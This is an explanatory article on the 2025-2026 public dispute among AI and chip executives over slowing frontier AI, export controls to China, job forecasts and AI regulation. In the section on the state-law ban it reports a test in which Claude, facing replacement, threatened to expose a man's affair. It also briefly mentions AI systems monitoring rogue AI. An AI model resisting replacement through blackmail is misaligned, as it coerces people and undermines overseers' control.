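# The dispute among AI executives over slowing frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

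## What slowing frontier AI means, and who took sides

Since 2025 the heads of AI companies and of their chip suppliers have argued in public about how fast the most capable AI systems should advance. At first they argued about how many jobs AI would destroy, whether American firms should sell advanced chips to China, and who should write the rules. Explicit calls to slow down came later. On June 4, 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading developer to ask openly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. After a security incident at OpenAI that July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, began to speak of a need to "pace" development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for doing so. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia until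 November 2026, rejected the idea.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A *chip supplier*, chiefly Nvidia, designs or sells the processors used to train and run those models. *Capability* is what a model can do, as distinct from how safely or reliably it behaves. *Alignment* is the work of getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Those who want to slow down fear that capability is growing too fast for alignment to keep up.

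*Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A *pause* is a temporary stop to some or all frontier training. Amodei (2026) stresses the difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He expects that progress would still seem fast.

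### Four ways to slow down

Even when pacing is distinguished from pausing, "slowing" can refer to quite different measures. One is to reduce training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, or at least slow its growth. Outsiders could check such a limit comparatively easily, because frontier training takes very large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. But a cap on compute would only partly hold back capability, because better training methods get more out of the same chips.

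Developers can also test a model for longer before they release it. This protects customers and the public from a system that its makers do not yet understand, but it does much less to restrain what happens inside the company. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company already had a stronger model than its ordinary customers could use. Staff can also use a new model to help build its successor while its release is delayed. By June 4, Axios reported, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

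A limit on AI-run AI research would directly target *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Amodei thinks that this has driven a drastic acceleration since about the summer of 2026, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all. The limit would apply even to models that a company uses internally and never releases. It is also hard to define. When a model already writes most of a laboratory's code, somebody has to decide where help for the engineers ends and automated research begins, and only people with access to the company's internal work could check that it complied.

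The fourth possibility is a full stop. It can be narrow and brief, like the pause in model training that Altman said the July incident forced on OpenAI. It can cover every laboratory for a fixed time, as campaigners proposed in 2023. It can also have no end date. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, and the same difficulty applies to the milder measures.

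These measures would also affect different businesses. Slower growth in compute would reduce chip orders, while longer testing would mostly delay a developer's income from a model it has already paid to train and might barely affect chip sales.

### The executives and what they sell

| Person | Post during the dispute | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Access to the Claude models |
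| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and access to the GPT models |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind, head of Google DeepMind in 2025 | Gemini models, through Google's products and cloud |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | The Grok models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Chiefly advertising; Meta has also given models away |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Head of AI at Microsoft | Software, cloud computing and AI assistants |
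| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia until November 12, 2026 | AI processors and complete data-center systems |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of AMD | Processors that compete with Nvidia's |

Nvidia became a party to this dispute through Huang's arguments against slowing, which he made before he left the company. On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that he had resigned with immediate effect and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would run the company until the board found a successor.

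The heads of the AI developers began with different views of the danger. Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, collected their positions in the spring of 2025. Musk put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at 20%. Hassabis had proposed new international institutions to monitor the technology, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Zuckerberg thought the safest course was to spread AI widely through open-source models (more strictly, *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), so that no single company or government controlled it. Amodei described nearly every decision he made as balanced on a knife's edge, because humanity might lose control if his company built too fast and authoritarian countries might win if it built too slowly.

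Amodei's answer to that dilemma was to keep building AI, but carefully. He calls his theory a *race to the top*, in which a careful company that also succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to adopt safer practices. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, was less hopeful about competition. She told Pillay that executives' public idealism often has little to do with the business logic behind their decisions, and that AI teams have had to skip steps to launch before a competitor.

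### The money between chip suppliers and developers

Nvidia's commercial interest in frontier AI is well documented. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers. Frontier developers account for a good part of this demand, either buying directly or renting machines from cloud companies that do. On the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia executives named Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the model builders whose rising spending on compute was a major source of growth. In its filing for the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself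 in those words.

Money also flows the other way, from Nvidia to the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI* that the two companies signed a letter of intent in September 2025, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter itself was not a payment, but Nvidia did put $30 billion into OpenAI in late February 2026. That was most of the more than $40 billion that The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) counted for the first four months of the year. Nvidia also has stakes in Anthropic and xAI. Huang said in April 2026 that he wanted to support "all" the companies building foundation models and not pick winners, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia pumps over 40 billion dollars into AI partners* (2026). Nvidia announced its investment in Anthropic alongside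 a technical partnership and an expansion of Claude on Microsoft's cloud, where it would run on Nvidia systems.

By July 26, 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments in AI and other companies and had committed another $25 billion. In *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, Osmonbekov (2026) calculated from Nvidia's results that it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 25, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025.

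In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee OpenAI's leases at a data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to $105 billion. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must cover defined portions of the rent and power bills. In return, the campus will house only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, for the twenty years of the leases. The first guarantees take effect in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029 at the earliest, and they lapse if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia says the arrangement is needed because AI developers want more computing capacity than lenders will finance on the developers' own credit.

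Critics call this circular financing, since Nvidia may be funding purchases of its own chips. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that the company is "double exposed" because if AI spending falters, both its sales and the value of its holdings fall. Gains on equity securities, most of them unrealized, supplied about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax income in the first half of its fiscal year. Nvidia is also exposed through its commitments to suppliers for future components and manufacturing capacity, which it raised from $119 billion to $279 billion between April and July 2026. It can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but it is still betting heavily that demand will not slow.

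All this gives Nvidia a strong reason to dislike any cap on compute. That does not make Huang's arguments wrong, and the developers have interests too. Amodei writes that frontier developers would lose no commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, which makes it an easy proposal for a company near the front. The two camps are also not fully separate, because Nvidia owns part of the two developers whose chief executives have asked for a slower pace.

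Other suppliers have such ties on a smaller scale. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI carried out its plan to install six gigawatts of AMD processors. Google designs its own AI chips, so it is both a developer and a supplier. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so it is somewhat less dependent on Nvidia, with which it is in dispute.

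### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

Campaigners had tried to stop frontier training once before. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should otherwise impose a moratorium. The letter agreed with OpenAI's earlier statement that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute, and said that point had come.

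The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not seek to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The Decoder reported that the first signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and three researchers from DeepMind. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but did not ask anyone to stop their work.

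No pause followed the letter. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, before the six months he had asked for were over. When the six months ended in September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk. That claim is fair, but it is much smaller than the pause the letter had called for.

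Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn plenty from present models. His objection is a good one against a pause for alignment research, but it is weaker against the rest of the 2023 proposal, which did not depend on capable models. Under that proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, outside auditors would enforce them, and governments would build regulators. Amodei's own 2026 plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company.

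Starting in 2023, developers adopted a conditional form of the pause. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The company defined dangerous levels of capability in advance, committed to testing its models against them, and promised to stop training more powerful ones if its safeguards were not ready in time. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

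A promise of this kind barely constrains a company until a model reaches the threshold. The company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. Pillay pointed out in 2025 that no law required companies to keep such promises. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, and months later it asked for a way to pause jointly with others.

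## Early 2025: chip exports and the race with China

The developers' conditional promises to pause were still in force at the start of 2025, but two events in the first six weeks made slowing hard to defend in Washington. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported in December that it trained a model at the level of GPT-4 for just $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). In January it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. On February 11, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that fretting about safety would not win the future.

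Governments had called the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. By the Paris meeting, AI had become more a source of geopolitical competition than a reason for cooperation, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement Anthropic published afterwards, he said the next one should focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on the security risks, and on the coming disruption to work. He asked governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure the dangers. He wanted governments to move faster but did not ask the companies to build more slowly.

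The day after Vance spoke, the editor of *The Economist* asked Amodei and Hassabis on stage whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb. Amodei's remark about decisions "balanced on the edge of a knife" was part of his answer. He added that he would feel at fault whichever way things went wrong, and that such decisions are too big for any one person, according to the transcript in Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026).

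### How a lead would buy time

Amodei proposed to escape the dilemma by keeping advanced chips from China. He had made the technical part of the case in January, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. It starts from scaling, the finding that more computation in training gives steadily better models. For illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching each level, by his guess about fourfold a year. But companies spend the savings on building smarter models, because those are worth so much, so cheaper training does not reduce their demand for chips.

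By Amodei's account, DeepSeek's low cost was unsurprising. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, and normal progress since then would have made an equally good model three or four times cheaper. Amodei judged DeepSeek's model about two times worse, so a cost roughly eight times lower would have been on trend. The headline figure also left out most of DeepSeek's spending. The company reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion.

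He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. If export controls were well enforced, China might keep producing models like DeepSeek's but be unable to build the most powerful ones. If China did get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might direct more of its talent and capital to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. That lead might become lasting, because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

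On February 5, Amodei argued that export controls could also give the United States time for caution. He was speaking to ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology. If the two countries were neck and neck, he said, each would have every reason to keep going. Opponents of American safety laws often said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". But with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He expected that gaining such a lead would require some acceleration as well as export controls, but only the controls would help without using up the time needed for safety. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

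In March, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei explained why he did not count on an agreement with China to slow down. He said laws could restrain companies in the United States and its allies, but with two rival powers pursuing a technology of such economic and military value, "it's hard to imagine them slowing down significantly". He hoped for narrow cooperation on the danger of AI systems acting on their own, if strong evidence of it appeared.

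The margin looks much smaller by Amodei's own estimate of the gap. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, and six months of care would have used up most of that lead. The two-year lead was what he hoped export controls might achieve. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he still argued that refusing to sell chips would provide "the time to handle this", because the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and they could work it out. But he also described America's adversaries as building the technology "at a similar pace".

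The two uses of a lead conflict. A country trying to make its lead permanent would pursue recursive self-improvement as fast as it could, which Amodei later advised against. A lead over China also does not stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei answered that a law could bind them all.

### The chip suppliers' answer

Nvidia's most immediate objection was lost sales. In January Amodei had called for a ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China. The H20 is inefficient for training models but good at running them. The Trump administration restricted it in April. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited press reports that Chinese firms had by then ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, on top of about a million shipped in 2024.

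Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also made a strategic argument. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that America's absence would not stop demand and that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, was already stepping in, Nolan reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (2025). He warned that the data centers Huawei was building in third countries would spread applications out of line with American norms. On April 30 he said in Washington that China was "not behind" in AI, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025).

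Nvidia thought that export controls might backfire, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) raises the same possibility. It argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with too few chips learn to use them more efficiently.

Amodei conceded much of this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that controls might stimulate Chinese chipmaking, and that Huawei would eventually close a gap of about four years. But he expected that to take ten or twenty years, and he had told ChinaTalk that the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. The disagreement therefore depends largely on when very powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects it within five years can accept a stronger Huawei in 2035, while someone who sees AI as a more ordinary industry, in which customers tend to stay with the technology they started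 on, has better reason to worry about giving up the Chinese market.

There was also a dispute about whether the controls had worked at all. Anthropic cited figures from the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese laboratories only threefold. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the embargo on high-end chips was his company's main constraint. Liang's remark is good evidence that the controls hurt. The compute figures are weaker evidence, because the United States imposed its first controls on AI chips in 2022, after Chinese growth had begun to slow.

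In a later post about the outlook for 2028, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful". It attributed the narrow gap between Chinese and American models to talent, loopholes and distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs). The claim that the controls succeeded is hard to test, because a wide gap would count as success and a narrow one would be blamed on poor enforcement.

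### Baby bumps and lobsters

The dispute became public over the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a chip export rule that the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, limits on most other countries and strict controls on adversaries such as China. It was due to take effect on May 15.

Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it, in its comment of April 29 and the next day in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also wanted more money for enforcement and a way for countries with secure data centers to get more chips through agreements with the United States. It cited processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps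 and graphics chips packed with live lobsters as examples of how inventive smugglers had become.

Nvidia's spokesperson dismissed the idea that anyone smuggled "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way, and said American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The spokesperson added, "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

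Anthropic's own footnotes show that the baby bump is a poor example. The woman was carrying more than 200 Intel processors made for ordinary computers, which are no use for training a frontier model. The lobster case did involve Nvidia chips. Anthropic also cited a South Korean company that sent 53,000 banned chips to China, but they were worth $12 million altogether, or about $226 each, compared with roughly $23,500 for an H100 at the prices in the same document.

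Anthropic's better evidence was a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers, which it described as a scheme to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia chips, and press reports of several smuggling operations with individual deals worth more than $100 million. Smuggling was evidently serious, but $390 million would buy fewer than 17,000 H100s, far short of the millions of chips that worried Amodei.

Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia would lose customers, while Anthropic would see a Chinese competitor short of chips when, by its own account, American laboratories could not get enough of them. Anthropic did turn away some business of its own. In Senate testimony for the company that December, Chhabra (2025) said that since September it had refused access to companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. The rule never took effect, because the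 Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it was rescinding it.

### Slowing AI or slowing one country

Export controls are a way to slow one country. In its comment, Anthropic praises the H20 restrictions as a measure "to slow China's AI progress" and hopes that the diffusion rule will bring billions of dollars of data-center investment to the United States. If chip factories can already sell everything they make, some of the capacity that would have served China will serve American developers instead. Frontier companies would then have more compute, while the world's total might barely change. Export controls are not a form of pacing, although they might make pacing safer later.

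Anthropic blurred the difference by giving different audiences different reasons. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a lead could allow six months of safety work. In its formal comment to the government, Anthropic wrote of "AI dominance" and "winning strategic competition" but never proposed using any of the lead for safety work. Nvidia also blurred the difference when it responded to a proposed rule on foreign sales by telling American firms to innovate, since the rule did not stop any of them from training a model at home.

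### The Senate hearing of May 8

American companies showed little interest in a law that would make them use their lead carefully. On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Altman, Lisa Su of AMD, Microsoft president Brad Smith, and Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. All four urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), and Axios (2025) described them as wanting minimal regulation and maximum government support. The hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", and Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) lists many subjects, from export controls to wireless connectivity, but not how fast capability should grow.

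Altman had changed his position most. In 2023 he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit the riskiest models. Fortune (2025) reported that he now opposed rules that might slow the country down and said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Such a requirement was close to his own earlier idea. According to Tech Brew (2025), Senator Brian Schatz remarked that nobody in the room was proposing European-style pre-approval. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood.

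Su said China was "certainly catching up". Smith favored export policies that would help American AI products spread abroad, a position close to Nvidia's. According to Tech Brew's summary, the executives wanted easier rules for building data centers and power supplies, protection from a patchwork of state laws, and intellectual-property rules that would let them keep training models.

The executives disagreed about technical standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop them. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (*Senator Cantwell Q&A*, Cantwell 2025). Even Cantwell, who argued for standards, presented them as a way to move fast.

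## Summer 2025: Nvidia's chief executive against Anthropic's

Three weeks after the Senate hearing, Amodei turned from chips to jobs. On May 28, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20%. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. Two weeks later Huang publicly attacked the forecast, and the argument soon spread to who should build AI and under what rules.

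### The job forecast

US unemployment was 4.2% that May, in a labor force of about 170 million. A rise to 10% would have put roughly ten million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% about 27 million. Axios wrote that this might happen if companies stopped opening new positions, stopped replacing people who left, and then gave the work to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Amodei expected the losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, especially among entry-level workers.

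Amodei was extrapolating from how fast models were improving. He gave Axios no calculation behind his figures, and the labor market showed little sign yet of such losses. Anthropic's research found that people mostly used AI to help with a job rather than to do it for them, though Amodei thought this could change in "a couple of years or less". Axios pointed to recent layoffs at Microsoft (6,000 people), Walmart (1,500) and the security company CrowdStrike (500), but quoted only CrowdStrike as linking its cuts to AI.

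Amodei also had a product to sell. He gave the interview a week after Anthropic released Claude 4, following a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. He knew that critics thought he was hyping it, and he acknowledged the contradiction between promoting the technology and warning about it, but said workers were still a little better off with a warning. At least one of his remedies, a "token tax", would have cost Anthropic money. The tax, named after the small pieces of text that a model processes, would send perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to the government for redistribution. He feared for democracy as well as for incomes, because he thought ordinary people have political leverage only while they create economic value.

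None of his remedies involved slowing development. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," he said, and he wanted instead to steer it ten degrees in another direction.

The unemployment Amodei predicted has not come so far. He repeated his warning in January 2026, but in May *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he was changing his account. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030 and could still come true, but the earliest date in his range has passed.

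### Huang in Paris

Huang gave his answer on June 11, 2025, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. When someone at a press briefing asked about the forecast, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He then listed what he took Amodei to believe, as Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, reported:

- "AI is so scary that only they should do it."
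- AI is so expensive that nobody else should do it.
- AI will put everybody out of work, "which explains why they should be the only company building it".

Huang thought that anyone who wanted safe technology should develop it openly. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said.

Huang accepted that AI would change everybody's job and make some obsolete, but he expected it to create many others. "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people," he said. He added that companies cutting jobs had run out of good ideas, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Rebuts Anthropic CEO’s Dire Prediction of AI Taking Jobs* (2025).

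This is too strong as a general rule. A company whose workers produce more will hire only if it can sell enough of the extra output, and American factories have produced more with fewer people for decades. Huang's argument is stronger for the economy as a whole, where past technologies eventually created more work than they destroyed. Axios conceded this, but thought AI might differ in its speed and in how many occupations it would affect at once. Huang himself had expected AI to reduce the value of some skills. According to Thubron's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, he said more than once in 2024 that learning to program would matter less, and that children should concentrate on fields such as biology, education, manufacturing or farming.

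At the same briefing, somebody asked Huang whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He said it would not if many AI systems watched any one that went rogue. He admitted there was little monitoring yet, but expected more as AI became cheaper. His proposal would take a lot of chips, and it would still require alignment, because the watching systems must themselves be reliable.

Huang had come to Paris to sell Nvidia's products. The company had just announced a partnership with Mistral, and he said it had more than 20 "AI factories", or large data centers, in the works across Europe. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also been attacking Amodei all week and echoed Huang's remarks, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim*.

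Anthropic replied the same day that Amodei had "never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". It said that he had called for a national transparency standard covering all AI developers, including Anthropic, and that he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs.

### Did Amodei want Anthropic to build AI alone?

Amodei responded in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published a profile in his newsletter, Big Technology, on July 29 and released the full conversation as a podcast the next day. Kantrowitz told Amodei that critics such as Huang accused him of thinking that only he could build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the whole industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei said, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025).

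Kantrowitz's version went a little further than Huang's remarks in Paris, which did not mention controlling the industry. But Huang did say there that Amodei wanted Anthropic to be the only company building AI. In the reports of the briefing, he cited no statement by Amodei to support this. The claim does not fit Amodei's call for a transparency standard for AI developers, which would make little sense if there were only one developer. Anthropic also published its safety research so that rivals could use it.

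Amodei did want to restrict who could build the most powerful systems, since the export controls he supported would keep Chinese companies from doing so. He also distrusted at least one American rival. Explaining why he had left OpenAI, he told Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone working for a dishonest leader was "just contributing to something bad". OpenAI's spokesperson told Kantrowitz that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves". Amodei presumably hoped to do better than OpenAI when he started Anthropic, but that does not mean he wanted every other company to stop.

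Amodei did say that frontier AI was expensive, but he did not conclude that others should stay out, as the charge about expense implies. To explain why developers lose money, he asked Kantrowitz to imagine a company that trains a $100 million model one year, a $1 billion model the next and a $10 billion model the year after. Each model earns back twice its cost, but the company still loses money every year because it is already paying for a much larger successor. Anthropic would not have been the obvious winner if only the richest companies could build AI, since it had raised a little under $20 billion and was competing with companies worth trillions. It had won its investors by promising to build equally good models for a tenth of the money.

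Huang exaggerated Amodei's forecast about jobs. Amodei had spoken of losing half of one class of jobs and of unemployment of up to 20%, not of everyone losing work. He also did not use the forecast to argue for a monopoly. He told Axios that he worried about a great concentration of wealth, and suggested taxing AI companies to spread the wealth.

### Two meanings of openness

Huang's remark about the dark room raised the question of how open AI development should be, which was a better question than any raised by his account of Amodei's motives. Amodei wanted developers to publish how they tested their models and what they did about the results, but they could still keep the models' weights secret. Huang wanted the work itself done in public, where many people could examine it.

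When Kantrowitz asked whether free models might take Anthropic's customers, Amodei called open source a "red herring". He said that anyone can read the source code of an ordinary program, but nobody can see inside a model in the same way, even with access to its weights. The work of many volunteers therefore does not add up as it does with ordinary software. He added that an open model is not really free, because somebody has to pay to run it. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, presented this as an answer to Nvidia, but Amodei was talking about competition from free models.

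His point is only a partial answer to Huang on safety. Researchers who have the weights can run their own tests, whereas under Amodei's standard the public would rely largely on each company's report of its own tests. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and some of them may train away its safeguards. Openness is therefore most beneficial for models that would do little damage if misused. Huang also directed the complaint at Anthropic alone, although OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best models secret too.

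Nvidia, which had just won a rollback of some of the export controls Amodei favored, replied sharply to Kantrowitz. It said that it supported safe and transparent AI, and that thousands of startups and open-source developers were making AI safer. "Lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation," it said. *Regulatory capture* means that a company shapes rules to serve its own interests. "That's not a 'race to the top' or the way for America to win," Nvidia added.

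The statement did not name a rule that Anthropic had captured. Export controls would hurt Chinese developers of closed models as much as Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek. The transparency standard would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, though Anthropic could comply easily because it already published most of what the standard would require.

### The ban on state AI laws

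Amodei had set out that standard on June 5, six days before Huang spoke in Paris, as an alternative to a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Commerce Committee, had suggested the idea at a hearing in May, and Republicans put a ten-year ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters feared that states would pass conflicting rules. Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported. Opponents called the ban a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability.

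In a *New York Times* op-ed, Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that nobody could say what it would do in ten. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he wrote that without a federal plan, the ban would leave states unable to act and the country with "no national policy as a backstop".

Amodei asked Congress and the White House for a law that would make developers adopt and publish policies for testing their models. They would also have to disclose how they planned to reduce the risks and what they had done after the tests to make sure their models were safe. To support this, he described a recent test of Claude. The model had access to a man's emails, which showed that he was about to replace it, and it threatened to tell his wife about an affair. Anthropic had published that result voluntarily, and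 Amodei wanted such disclosure to be compulsory.

Amodei's proposal was mild, with no limit on training and no requirement for government approval before release. He supported the administration's efforts to make AI infrastructure easier to build, and he wanted the country to "make rapid progress, beat China" and build trustworthy AI. He also accepted much of the argument for the ban. He understood the worry about a patchwork of state laws, wanted those laws to be narrow, and was willing to let a national standard replace them. He objected to removing them before Congress had agreed on anything to replace them.

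The ban failed, mostly for other reasons. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She reached a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, but the deal collapsed during the Senate's long session of votes on the bill, according to Inside Privacy. Blackburn then offered an amendment to delete the ban. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) recorded that the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban.

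Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment to strike the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted for it, and the margin exaggerates how many senators had opposed the moratorium from the start. The vote was also not an endorsement of Amodei's warnings. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and hoped for a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Most Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium, which would have taken power from their states.

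In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House took up the idea again, drafting a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

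### The race to the top

In answer to Huang, Amodei argued for a race to the top, in which companies copy a careful rival's safety practices and everyone benefits no matter who wins. He told Kantrowitz that in a race to the bottom, everyone tries to release products as fast as possible. Whoever wins that race, he said, somebody will build an unsafe system and everyone will suffer.

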